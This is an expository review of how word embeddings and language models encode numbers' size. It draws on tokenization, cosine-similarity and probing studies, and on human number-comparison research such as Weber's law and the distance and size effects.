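# Numerical magnitude and number lines in word embeddings and language models

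## What it means for a text-trained model to represent a number's size

Word embeddings and language models learn how people use words by training on large amounts of text. Both represent a word, or a piece of one, as a vector, which is a list of numbers that training adjusts to help predict neighbouring or following words. They learn vectors for numerals in the same way. No one specifies that 52 is more than 7, or that "52" can describe a quantity, such as fifty-two apples. The learned vectors still encode much of this information, including the order of numbers, their approximate size and often their exact digits.

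Magnitude is how large a number is, as distinct from how people write it. Numbers that look alike are not always close in size. For example, 100 and 900 share two digits but differ by 800, while 99 and 100 share no digits but differ by 1. A system that learns only from text starts with written symbols, so anything it learns about size must come from the contexts in which those symbols appear. Most of the detailed evidence comes from open models with up to about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because outsiders can inspect them. Larger commercial models may differ.

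### From numeral to vector

Before a language model processes a sentence, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list. Most lists are built with byte pair encoding. Singh and Strouse (2024) explain in *Tokenization counts* that this procedure starts from single characters and repeatedly adds the most common adjacent pair to the list as a new token. The resulting tokenizers can split numbers inconsistently. In the tokenizer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a number like 710 could have its own token while 711 had none, and four-digit numbers were split in several different ways.

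Developers have since adopted more consistent rules for splitting numbers into tokens. Mistral 7B, Google's Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen models use a separate token for each digit. Newer versions of Meta's Llama and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Every integer from 0 to 999 is therefore a single token in Llama 3.

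Llama 3 groups the digits of longer numbers from the left. *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, found that the model's tokenizer always takes three digits at a time and leaves any remainder at the end. It therefore splits 1234 into 123 and 4, whereas a thousands separator would split it into 1 and 234.

| Numeral | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | Mistral 7B |
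|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7 | (space) 7 |
| 52 | 52 | 5 · 2 | (space) 5 · 2 |
| 1234 | 123 · 4 | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 | (space) 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 |

The token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) indicate an extra space token in Mistral, which matters little for the digits themselves. Grouping digits from the left matters more because the same token then stands for different amounts. For example, "123" means 123 tens in 1234, 123 hundreds in 12345 and 123 thousands in 123456.

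Singh and Strouse measured how much this could reduce accuracy in the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also grouped digits in threes from the left. Take 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The addends are split into 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, and the answer into 118, 315, 36, so the tokens do not line up by place value. Inserting commas makes the splits fall at the thousands and millions instead. On 90 such problems, commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as "#", helped GPT-3.5 about as much, which suggests that the improvement came from the grouping rather than from familiarity with commas. In a larger set of problems where the sum was longer than both addends, GPT-3.5 without separators got only 8.25% right. All of its wrong answers of the correct length had the wrong fourth digit, the first digit of the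 second token.

For closed models, outsiders can mostly only count tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) counted them for two of Anthropic's Claude models in September 2026 by sending increasingly long strings of digits to the company's token-counting service. The count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and at every third digit after that, up to the fortieth. This is consistent with splitting the number into groups of three digits from the start, but grouping from the end would produce the same counts.

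After the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the model looks up a learned vector for each one, called its embedding. The embedding of "52" is the same in "52 apples" and "Route 52". The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier tokens. A token's vector after any layer is called a hidden state. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states is a list of 4,096 numbers. Older word-embedding methods have only the lookup table and no hidden states.

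A model whose tokenizer splits numbers into digits has embeddings for 5 and 2 but not for 52. The hidden state at the "5" can't represent fifty-two either, because it is computed only from the text up to that point, which doesn't include the "2". The model can first represent the whole number at its last digit, some layers above the embeddings. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, therefore took their measurements at the last token of each number and left the earliest layers out of their averages. A finding about "the embedding of 52" in Llama 3 and one about "the representation of 52" in Mistral may be about rather different things.

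### Two ways to read a vector

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, using the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, so their similarity is about 0.71. The vectors (1, 1) and (3, 3) have a similarity of 1 because their lengths don't affect the result. If a model stored a number's size purely as the length of a vector, all numbers would therefore look identical by cosine similarity, and only straight-line distance would show the difference.

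A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property from vectors. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds up the results to produce an output, such as an estimate of the number's value. Researchers fit the weights on some numbers and test them on others. Testing on new numbers is essential. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that a probe trained on 26 numbers fitted them perfectly at every layer, but rightly disregards this result because a probe with 4,096 entries to combine can always fit 26 values perfectly.

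Probes also show that tokenization affects which digits can be read from a model's hidden state. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small four-layer models to add three-digit numbers, writing the units digit first. Some models produced the answer as one token and others digit by digit, and the researchers varied the input format separately. They probed the hidden state at the equals sign. By the last layer, all three digits of the result were readable in models that produced the whole answer at once, but only the units digit was readable in models that produced one digit at a time, with probe accuracy for the other two near chance. The input format made almost no difference.

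Full-sized open models behave similarly. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), probes on Llama 3 could read every digit of a three-digit sum just before the model produced it. On Gemma and Mistral, which were about to write only the hundreds digit, accuracy for the units digit stayed below 0.24. A probe may therefore miss a digit only because the model doesn't need it yet. Few studies guard against such effects. When Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning, only about a tenth reported how the models split numbers into tokens, and 69% compared models with different schemes without mentioning the difference.

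### How people compare numbers

Many of researchers' questions about these vectors come from psychology. An educated adult can say which of two digits is larger with almost no errors, and Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked how. People might compare digits as they compare lengths or weights, recall a stored answer for every pair, or count the steps between the two. The experimenters showed participants two numerals and timed how long they took to press the key on the side of the larger one, as *Empirical and Theoretical Studies on Number Comparison* describes the task.

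People comparing two numbers are slower and make more errors when the numbers are close together, so 5 against 6 takes longer than 5 against 9 (the distance effect). For the same gap, they are also slower when the numbers are larger, so 8 against 9 takes longer than 1 against 2 (the size effect). Moyer and Landauer proposed that both effects follow from the ratio of the two numbers. In their formula, as restated in *Symbolic Number Comparison Is Not Processed by the Analog Number System* (Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova, 2018), reaction time grows with log(L / (L − S)), where L is the larger number and S the smaller. With natural logarithms, the expression is 0.12 for 1 against 9, 0.69 for 1 against 2, and 2.20 for 8 against 9. It correlated with the measured reaction times at r = 0.75. Moyer and Landauer's later note, *Determinants of reaction time for digit inequality judgments* (1973),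 points out that the equation originally described judgements of physical magnitudes, which is why they suspected that comparing symbols resembles perception.

Such ratio effects follow Weber's law, under which the smallest difference a person can notice between two quantities is proportional to their size. Someone who needs a 20% difference can just tell 10 from 12, and 100 from 120, but not 100 from 102. In the nineteenth century Gustav Fechner explained the law by proposing that the mind places quantities on a logarithmic scale. Applied to numbers, this gives the mental number line, on which a number n sits at log n. With natural logarithms, 1 and 2 are 0.69 apart, while 8 and 9 are only 0.12 apart. So are 80 and 90, because their ratio is the same. If every position is equally blurred, pairs with a ratio close to 1 are hard to tell apart, which explains both the distance effect and the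 size effect.

Dehaene pointed out in *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law* (2003) that an evenly spaced line predicts the same behaviour as a logarithmic one if the blur grows in proportion to the number. If the blur is a fifth of the number, 1 and 2 have blurs of 0.2 and 0.4 and are rarely confused, while 8 and 9, also one unit apart, have blurs of 1.6 and 1.8 and are confused more often. Reaction times alone can hardly distinguish the two accounts, so Dehaene turned to Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller's recordings from monkey brain cells that respond to particular quantities of dots. The response curves had the same width for every quantity when plotted on a logarithmic scale. A power function, another kind of compressed scale, fitted almost as well over the range from 1 to 5.

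The idea of a single mental line is in more doubt for written numbers. In *Is Numerical Comparison Digital?*, Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler (1990) asked 35 French volunteers to judge whether two-digit numbers were larger or smaller than 55. Response times fell smoothly with the logarithm of the distance from 55 (r = 0.91), and the units digit affected them even when the tens digit already settled the answer. This supports the idea that people compare whole magnitudes. But response times also jumped by 84 milliseconds between 49 and 50, compared with an average of 13 for neighbouring steps. Dehaene (2007) also presented evidence, which he called speculative, that learning number symbols shifts the line from logarithmic to linear spacing.

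Krajcsi and colleagues defend a different account of number symbols. They attribute the distance effect to links between related numbers, like those between related words in a mental dictionary, and the size effect to frequency, because people meet small numbers more often and process them faster. This account's predictions are so close to those of the ratio account (a correlation of 0.89, ignoring sign) that a good fit to one is weak evidence against the other. When people compared digits and arrays of dots, the ratio account fitted the dot results well but the digit results only with systematic errors. *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison* (Garsmeur, Morand and Knops, 2026) reports a test with two-digit numbers and decimals. If a single number line produced both effects, people with a strong distance effect should also have a strong size effect. This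 was true for dots, but for written numbers it was true only among participants who clearly showed both effects.

The frequency account is especially relevant to a text-trained model because the model learns only from the statistics of text, where small numbers are far more common than large ones. In his study of Weber's law, Cacioli counted about six million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in web text and found that frequency fell roughly as a power of the number's size, so that a number ten times as large appeared about a sixth as often. A model has no meaningful reaction time to indicate how hard a comparison is, so *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026), like earlier research, uses cosine similarity instead, on the assumption that the more similar two number vectors are, the harder the comparison should be. Similarity scores alone cannot confirm this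 assumption about how the model uses the vectors.

### Order, spacing, exact identity and use

"The model represents the size of numbers" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often taken for evidence of another.

The weakest claim is that the numbers are in order along some direction. Suppose a model places 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at positions 0, 1, 10, 11 and 50. The order is correct, so a test based only on ranks would produce a perfect score. But 2 and 3 are nine times as far apart as 3 and 4, which matches neither an evenly spaced nor a logarithmic number line. Testing a claim about spacing therefore requires measuring the distances between the numbers' positions.

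A number line can have the correct spacing without identifying exact numbers. Suppose every number from 1 to 1,000 is placed at its natural logarithm, and each position is then blurred by up to 0.05. The whole line is 6.9 long, so a logarithmic curve still fits almost perfectly, and 1 and 2 remain well apart. But the position of 520 could now belong to any number from 495 to 546, so this line is not precise enough for adding 520 to another number. A model can also identify numbers exactly without any number line, for instance if each number has its own random vector, unrelated to those of its neighbours.

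Whether researchers can recover an exact number from a model's hidden states may depend on the form of encoding their probe assumes. Levy and Geva tested this with numbers up to 2,000. A probe for the value as a whole was right less than 1% of the time. They also trained a separate probe for each decimal digit, which placed the digit's ten possible values around a circle. Together, the digit probes recovered the complete number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B.

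Finally, a model can represent a number's size without using it. If a model kept the exact number in one entry of its hidden state, but every later layer multiplied that entry by zero, a probe would read the number perfectly, yet erasing it would change no answer. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to alter the hidden state during a run and check whether the answer changes as predicted. In his study of Weber's law, Cacioli pushed hidden states along the direction that tracked magnitude while the model compared two quantities. This had 4.1 times the effect of a push in a random direction in early layers, but only 1.2 times the effect in later layers, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest. The later layers may still use magnitude in some form that a push along a straight line does not affect.

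Correct answers are also weak evidence that a model uses numbers' sizes. A model may answer that 9 is more than 8 because it uses their sizes, or because its training text contained that comparison many times. Moyer and Landauer considered the second possibility for people in 1967, in the form of a stored answer for every pair of numbers.

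## Distances between number words in vectors learned from text

According to the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. A model that learns by predicting words ends up with similar vectors for words that fit the same contexts. "Seven" and "eight" both fit "there are ___ birds on the tree" and "the shop opens at ___ o'clock", so their vectors should be close together. "Seventy" fits the first sentence but not the second, so its vector should be farther from that of "seven". The model needs no notion of quantity to produce this pattern. Researchers can test the prediction by measuring the distances between the vectors, without training a probe.

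### Number words from two to twenty

The most thorough check is Rinaldi and Marelli (2019), *The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber’s law*, which used English vectors from a small neural network trained with the "continuous bag of words" method. The network predicts a missing word from the two words on either side of it. During training, it has to distinguish the true word from ten random alternatives, and the vectors change slightly after each error. The training text contained 2.8 billion words from web pages, English Wikipedia and the British National Corpus, and each word's vector had 400 numbers.

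Rinaldi and Marelli used the words from "two" to "twenty", leaving out "one" because it often serves as a pronoun. For each of the 171 pairs of these 19 words, they calculated a vector distance, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity. This distance correlated with the numerical difference at r = 0.76. For instance, "five" is closer to "four" and "six" than to "three" and "seven". To test how exact the match was, they randomly shifted the numerical differences by 1 and recalculated the correlation, repeating this 10,000 times. The true differences correlated more strongly with the vector distances in 96% of the runs.

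This is the distance effect. For the size effect, Rinaldi and Marelli needed a measure of how precisely people use each word, and they chose the variance of the entries in its vector:

variance = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

Here n is the number of entries and μ is their average. The researchers interpret high variance as a sign that a word appears in many different contexts. Variance rose with the size of the number (r = 0.82), and they concluded that writers use larger number words less precisely. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker. Within each half of the range, the correlation dropped to 0.58 (two to ten) and 0.47 (eleven to twenty), and with only nine or ten words, neither would be significant by a standard test. Variance also depends heavily on a vector's length, which can reflect how common a word is as well as how varied its uses are.

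Weber's law concerns ratios, so the researchers then predicted the ratio of each pair (the smaller number divided by the larger) from the vector distance and the two variances. This regression accounted for 80% of the variation. In their view, the difference between how people speak about two and four is about the same as the difference for four and eight, because both pairs have a ratio of 0.5.

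That fit is weaker evidence for Weber's law than it looks. For numbers from 2 to 20, a regression on the two numbers alone, without the vectors, explains 94% of the variation in their ratio. Any measure that rises steadily with the size of a number will therefore predict ratios quite well, whether the underlying number line is compressed or evenly spaced. The result does show that the vectors carry information about the size of both numbers.

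Word frequency is one such measure. In this corpus the logarithm of a number word's frequency correlated with the number's size at r = −0.90, and the frequencies of the two words alone accounted for 77% of the variation in ratio, almost as much as the three vector measures did. Adding vector distance to the frequencies raised this to 83%, and adding both variances raised it to 85%. The vectors therefore contain some information about the ratio that frequency doesn't, mostly in the distances between them.

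Counting is another possible source of the pattern. In a text that only counts upwards, with two words of context on each side, "seven" appears among five, six, eight and nine, and "eight" among six, seven, nine and ten. The two words share six and nine as neighbours, whereas "seven" and "twelve" share none. Training only on such lists would place nearby numbers closer together than numbers five or more apart, even though the lists never refer to a quantity of anything.

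Rinaldi and Marelli partly addressed this problem by counting how often the two words of each pair occurred in the same sentence, as in "two or three times a week". When they controlled for these counts, the correlation between vector distance and numerical difference fell only from 0.76 to 0.74. This largely rules out set phrases as the explanation. It is weaker evidence against counting, because two words can become similar by sharing neighbours even if they seldom occur together.

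They also tried months and weekdays, which people likewise learn as a sequence. The same regression accounted for only 25% of the variation for months, and for 11% or 37% for weekdays, depending on whether the week began on Monday or Sunday. So a memorised order does not automatically produce the result found for numbers. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because December is next to January but eleven steps away on the researchers' scale, and a ratio between months has no obvious meaning.

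The pattern held for English number words up to fifty and in eight other languages: Dutch, German, Italian, French, Russian, Hindi, Chinese and Esperanto. The models for these languages differed in their training text and settings, so the result is unlikely to depend on one particular set-up. Esperanto was included to test the role of cultural history, since it was invented in the nineteenth century. But most people who write Esperanto learned to count in another language, so it is hardly an independent case.

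Rinaldi and Marelli attribute the pattern to the approximate number system, a mental capacity for estimating quantities that infants and many animals share with adults. They propose that this system shapes how people use number words even when they are not comparing anything, and that vectors learned from text reflect this use. They concede that they have no causal account of how this happens. The distances between vectors fit their proposal, but also the simpler explanation that people mention small numbers more often and in different situations than large ones.

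### Predicting how people compare numbers

If the vectors reflect something about how people process numbers, they should help predict people's behavior. Rinaldi, Parente and Marelli (2021), in *Toward a unified account of nonsymbolic and symbolic representations of number*, asked 41 Italian students to compare pairs of number words from *quattro* (4) to *sedici* (16), and pairs of arrays of 4 to 16 dots. Half of the students had to pick the larger number in each pair, and the other half the smaller.

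The researchers tested two predictors of reaction time, the true ratio of the numbers and an estimate of that ratio from Italian word vectors, which used the same distance and variance measures as before. The two predictors correlated at 0.70, too closely to put both in one regression, so the researchers fitted them separately and compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion. This score measures how closely a model fits, with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower is better.

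| Task | Better predictor of reaction time | Lead in reaction time | Lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number words | Text-derived estimate | 221 | 117 |
| Dot arrays | True ratio | 1,083 | 1,129 |

These leads are very large by the standards of the criterion. Both predictors worked to some extent in both tasks, but people's responses to number words followed how Italians write about numbers more closely than they followed the numbers' actual ratio.

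Rinaldi and colleagues relied less on an inborn number sense this time and explained the results by efficient coding, the principle that a system with limited capacity represents common things more precisely than rare ones. People meet number words in language and quantities of dots in the visible world, so each task should reflect the statistics of its own environment. This explanation is close to the frequency account of human number comparison, and the analysis can't separate the two because it compared the vectors with the true ratio, not with word frequency. A student might respond faster to *quattro* than to *quattordici* because *quattro* is more familiar. The vectors covered only number words, so the study doesn't show whether digits behave the same way.

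### Nearest neighbours, and whether "3" equals "three"

The nineteen number words are a small sample, and they are very common words. In *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2019) tested 2,260 numerals written in digits, using public word vectors that many language-processing systems used at the time. Some vectors came from skip-gram, a version of word2vec that predicts the words around a given word. Others came from GloVe, which fits vectors to counts of how often words occur together, and from FastText, which extends skip-gram by building each word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling.

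The researchers used three tests of decreasing strictness. The vector for 3 passed the strictest if its nearest neighbour among all the numerals was the vector for 4. It passed the second if it was closer to 4 than to 5, and the third if it was closer to 4 than to 1,000,000. The researchers avoided ties such as 2 and 4, which are equally far from 3. They then ran the same tests across formats, for example checking whether "3" was closer to "three" than to "billion".

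| Vectors | Nearest of all (%) | Closer to the next number than the one after (%) | Closer to the next number than the farthest (%) | "3" closer to "three" than to the farthest word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 6 billion tokens, 300 entries | 18.4 | 62.9 | 84.0 | 88.9 |
| GloVe, 42 billion tokens | 5.2 | 55.6 | 91.9 | 10.2 |
| FastText, Wikipedia | 13.9 | 60.0 | 96.2 | 41.7 |
| Skip-gram, window of 5 | 8.9 | 55.4 | 96.4 | 14.3 |
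| Random vectors | 0.04 | 49.8 | 49.3 | 41–57 |

The vectors clearly separate small numbers from huge ones. FastText might separate them partly by spelling, since numbers of similar size have similar digit counts, but skip-gram ignores spelling and did just as well. The vectors were much worse at distinguishing numbers close in size. Even the best set gave the right nearest neighbour less than a fifth of the time. That is still hundreds of times better than chance, so the vectors retain some local order.

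Naik and colleagues retrained the three kinds of model on 1.5 billion tokens of news and Wikipedia text and ran 31,860 tests on each. With more numerals, the models' accuracy at finding the nearest number fell to 0.09% or less, and their choices between the nearest and second-nearest numbers were close to chance. On the easier test, which compared the nearest number with the farthest, word2vec still scored 94% and FastText 98%. Training only on sentences that contained numbers made no significant difference.

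The words that follow numbers help to explain this. In a sample of a million sentences, the researchers looked for the nouns that best distinguished numbers between 1 and 10 from larger ones. Small numbers came before "percent", "million" and the names of months. Numbers above 3,000 came before "block", as in the 9600 block of a street, and those above 100,000 before "refugees". Contexts like these can help a model distinguish 9,600 from 7, but they are little help in deciding whether 9,600 is closer to 9,700 than to 9,800, because an address could contain any of the three.

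The models did far worse at matching digits to words. In every public set of vectors, the number word nearest to a numeral was its own name, such as "three" for "3", less than 2% of the time. Several sets scored well below chance on even the easiest version of the test. In the GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion tokens, for example, nine in ten numerals were closer to the most distant number word than to their own name. Writers use "3" in places like tables and dates and "three" in running prose, and this difference seems to have outweighed the shared meaning.

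### The numbers 1 to 9 inside language models

In 2023 a team that included Sashank Varma tested whether the same distances appear in language models, whose hidden states change with the sentence. The team studied six models of the BERT and GPT-2 generation, most with 110 to 140 million parameters. It used the numbers from 1 to 9, written as digits and as words, and substituted cosine similarity for human reaction time.

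The distance effect appeared in every model. A straight line relating similarity to numerical difference had an average R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This somewhat overstates how regular the effect is, because the team first averaged all pairs with the same difference, which removed the scatter between individual pairs and left only eight points to fit. The last point came from a single pair, 1 and 9. The ratio effect was also clear, but the size effect was less regular, and the team considered it reliable only for digits.

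The same team arranged the nine numbers along a single line that preserved the distances between their vectors as well as possible. The positions only loosely resembled a logarithmic number line. Their correlation with the logarithms of the numbers averaged 0.56 and was highest for GPT-2, at 0.83 for digits. Most of the mismatch came from 2 and 9, which sat too far along the line. Prices such as 9.99 may give 9 an unusual role in text. On average, the match weakened from the first layer to the last.

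Varma, Zhimin Hu and Lanhao Niu later tested whether the arrangement stays the same when the task changes. They wrote five sentences for each of several uses of a number. Some described a quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples"), while others involved comparison, arithmetic, counting on or back by one, or properties such as being odd or prime. They fed these sentences to BERT, GPT-2, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics, and recorded the hidden state at the number's position, about three quarters of the way through each model's layers.

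The researchers compared the tasks with Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and resizes one set of points to match another as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch, called the disparity, is 0 when the two sets have the same shape. Across models, the average disparity between tasks was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when the researchers shuffled which vector belonged to which number. The numbers therefore keep much the same positions relative to one another whether the sentence is about apples or addition. But these positions lie in different parts of the vector space for different tasks. In the mathematical Qwen model, the main directions of variation for one task typically captured less than 20% of the variation in another.

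Some of this consistency may come from the wording of the sentences. In "the number after two is three", the model has already processed "two" when it reaches "three", and in the matching sentence for 4 it has already processed "three". Neighbouring numbers therefore follow contexts that also contain neighbouring numbers. The sentences about quantities don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

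The size effect again depended on the task. In the mathematical Qwen model, it held for "greater than" sentences and for the next number up, but not for "smaller than" sentences or the next number down. If cosine similarity measured how hard two numbers are to tell apart, the difficulty of telling 8 from 9, relative to telling 1 from 2, would change with the wording. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the logic of the task affects the model's representations more than general magnitude does.

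They also measured how the mathematical model separates a number's magnitude from its other properties. They fitted one direction to magnitude and drew another from the average odd number to the average even number. The two were 88.8 degrees apart, almost a right angle, so moving a number in the odd-to-even direction hardly changes its position along the magnitude direction. The direction from primes to composite numbers was 68.8 degrees from the magnitude direction.

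The choice of numbers explains much of this contrast. From 1 to 9, the odd numbers and the even numbers both average 5, so the two groups do not differ in average size. The primes (2, 3, 5 and 7) average 4.25 and the composites (4, 6, 8 and 9) average 6.75, so a line from the primes to the composites has to point partly towards larger numbers. The right angle between parity and size can therefore arise even if the model has not learned to separate the two.

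Digits and words still occupied separate regions, as the older word vectors suggested they might, but the layouts within the two regions were nearly parallel. "3" sat among the digits roughly where "three" sat among the words. This is compatible with the findings of Naik and colleagues, who tested only whether "3" was closer to "three" than to other number words. Two layouts can have the same shape but be shifted relative to each other along the direction of increasing size, so that "3" is nearer to "eight" than to "three". The newer result covers only nine very common numbers and averages or pools many sentences, so it does not show whether "4,718" and its written-out form line up in the same way.

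### From similarity to answers

A language model's confidence in its answers is a more direct measure of difficulty than cosine similarity. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 whether one number was less or greater than another and recorded the probability it gave to the correct "yes" or "no". Direct questions were too easy, so they assigned the two numbers to x and y and asked it to compare those instead. Confidence rose with the difference between the numbers, both for the words "one" to "nine" and for hundreds.

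This supports the link between similarity and difficulty, and it is also relevant to the counting explanation. Shaki and colleagues asked GPT-3 which of two letters comes earlier in the alphabet, and which of two months comes earlier in the year. If a memorised sequence were enough to produce a distance effect, both comparisons should have shown one. Letters showed no effect, and months showed the reverse, because GPT-3 was more confident about consecutive months than about distant ones. Comparisons of animals by size did show a distance effect. However, the questions about letters and months were direct, so the difference in wording may explain part of the contrast.

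Models that arrange number vectors similarly may answer questions about numbers differently. Cacioli found almost the same logarithmic arrangement of numbers in Llama and Mistral, but Mistral scored exactly 50% on questions such as whether 47 or 83 is larger, because its choice depended on the position of the answer.

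## Decoding a number's value with trained probes

Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so if only a few of a word vector's 300 entries vary with a number's size, differences in topic, format and frequency can outweigh the differences in size. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a probe to predict a number's value from its vector. The probe learns to give weight to the entries that help with the prediction and little to the rest. Probes recover much more information about size than distances between vectors do, but their results are easier to misread.

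### Training and testing a regression probe

Suppose researchers want to read the integers from 0 to 999 from a model's embeddings. They collect the vector for each number and pair it with the value they want to predict, usually the number itself or its logarithm. Then they shuffle the numbers and set aside a fifth of them for testing. On the other 800, they fit a linear regression:

predicted value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ + b

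Here x₁ to xₚ are the entries of a number's vector. Fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimize the total squared error on the training numbers. A common variant, ridge regression, adds a penalty for large weights, which makes the probe less sensitive to quirks of the training numbers.

In a toy example, the vector for 10 is (1, 5), the vector for 20 is (2, 3) and the vector for 40 is (4, 6). The only weights that fit all three are 10 and 0, with a constant of 0. If the vector for 30 is (3, 1), the probe correctly predicts 30, though 30 was not in its training data. If the vector for 30 is instead (7, 1), the probe predicts 70, and its perfect fit to the training numbers was a coincidence.

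Two common measures of a probe's accuracy are root mean squared error and R². Root mean squared error is roughly the size of a typical miss, in the same units as the numbers. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. For the numbers 0 to 999, a probe that always guessed the average would have a typical error of 289 and an R² of 0. A probe with a typical error of 29 would have an R² of 0.99, but it still couldn't reliably tell 500 from 520.

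### Word vectors in 2019

In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) used probes to investigate an unexpected result from NAQANet, a question-answering model. On a reading test that involves numbers, NAQANet scored 49 out of 100 overall but 89 on questions about which of two things was larger. The model had no component for magnitude, so the information had to come from its embeddings.

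The researchers trained probes for three tasks: picking the largest of five numbers chosen to be close together, decoding a number's value, and adding two numbers given only their vectors. For each task, they trained on 80% of the integers in a range, tested on the other 20%, and averaged the results over five random splits.

They compared GloVe and word2vec with the newer models ELMo, which builds each word's vector from its characters, and BERT, which splits rarer words into pieces. They also tested random vectors and small networks that read a numeral digit by digit. The table shows their results for the numbers 0 to 999, with small neural networks as probes.

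| Vectors | Largest of five (%) | Typical error in decoding | Typical error in adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23 | 293 | 410 |
| word2vec | 78 | 19 | 21 |
| GloVe | 78 | 14 | 17 |
| ELMo | 88 | 13 | 16 |
| BERT | 62 | 29 | 68 |
| Character network, untrained | 87 | 10 | 14 |
| Character network, trained with the probe | 93 | 5 | 8 |

The results for word2vec and GloVe are the most informative because both treat each numeral as an indivisible unit, so nothing in their training shows that 417 begins with a 4. Whatever a probe decodes from these vectors must come from the contexts in which people write the number. Naik and colleagues found that GloVe seldom placed a number closest to its neighbour, which is consistent with the probe results, since a typical error of 14 is far too large to tell neighbours apart.

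The character-level results are harder to interpret because a numeral's value can be read from its spelling. Even an untrained character network with random weights preserved enough of the spelling for a probe to decode numbers more accurately than from ELMo or GloVe. ELMo's good score is therefore weak evidence of what it learned from text. Wallace and colleagues suspect that BERT did worst because it can split numbers of similar size in very different ways.

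A poor score can also result from limitations of the probe. A number can be recovered exactly from its logarithm, but when the researchers gave the network the logarithm instead of the vector, it still had a typical error of 276 on the range from 0 to 9,999. With GloVe vectors, the same kind of network had a typical error of 174.

The probes did poorly on numbers outside their training range. When probes trained on numbers between −500 and 500 were tested on numbers from −2,000 to 2,000, BERT predictions for larger numbers mostly stayed near the highest training value, while word2vec predictions fell almost steadily as the true numbers rose. Other probes learned to pick the largest of five numbers up to 150. On numbers from 151 to 160, they were right 19% of the time with GloVe, no better than chance, and 65% of the time with ELMo. These failures show that a probe can learn a formula that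 works only over a limited range. The vectors may still contain information about larger numbers, since neural networks often extrapolate badly.

The study tested GloVe and word2vec only on numerals in their vocabularies. Jiang, Nian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Numeral Embedding* that this left word vectors untested on rarer numerals.

### Hidden states in Llama 2 and Mistral

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2025) applied the method to language models, over a much wider range of numbers. They wrote 9,000 questions such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?", 1,000 for each length from two to ten digits. They fed these to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and to Mistral 7B, and recorded the hidden states at every layer. These models process numbers one digit at a time, so the researchers probed for each number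 at its last digit, and for the model's answer at the last token of the question.

The numbers ranged from 10 to almost 10 billion. The largest would have dominated a regression on the raw values, so the researchers used ridge regression to predict the base-2 logarithm, which increases by 1 each time a number doubles. The correlation and R² were very high at every layer, including the first, and fell slightly in late layers. But at every layer, the decoded number was within 1% of the true one less than half the time.

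A worked example shows how both can be true. Suppose a probe's prediction is too high by 0.1 on the logarithmic scale. Since 2^0.1 is about 1.07, the decoded number is about 7% too large:

| True number | Decoded number | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,072 | 72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,071,773 | 71,773 |

The logarithms in Zhu and colleagues' data had a standard deviation of about 8.6, so if a probe's errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, R² would still be 0.9999. But only about 11% of the decoded numbers would be within 1% of the truth. To identify 1,000 exactly by rounding, the probe would need an error below about 0.0007.

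Zhu and colleagues suggested two explanations for the imprecision: the models might store numbers only roughly, or in a form that a linear probe can't capture. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe, which seemed to support the first explanation. Later work supports the second. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also found that linear probes did poorly on three-digit arithmetic. But in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues used a probe that assumes wave-like patterns, and recovered numbers up to 999 almost perfectly from the embeddings of most models they tested. Kadlčík's team tested different models from Zhu's, but Levy and Geva's digit probes succeeded on Mistral 7B, which Zhu's team also studied.

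### Fitting by chance or from memory

A linear probe with more weights than training numbers can almost always fit them exactly, as happened with the 26 numbers in Cacioli's study of Weber's law. It can do so even with random vectors in place of the embeddings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies such spurious correlations as a considerable risk of probing.

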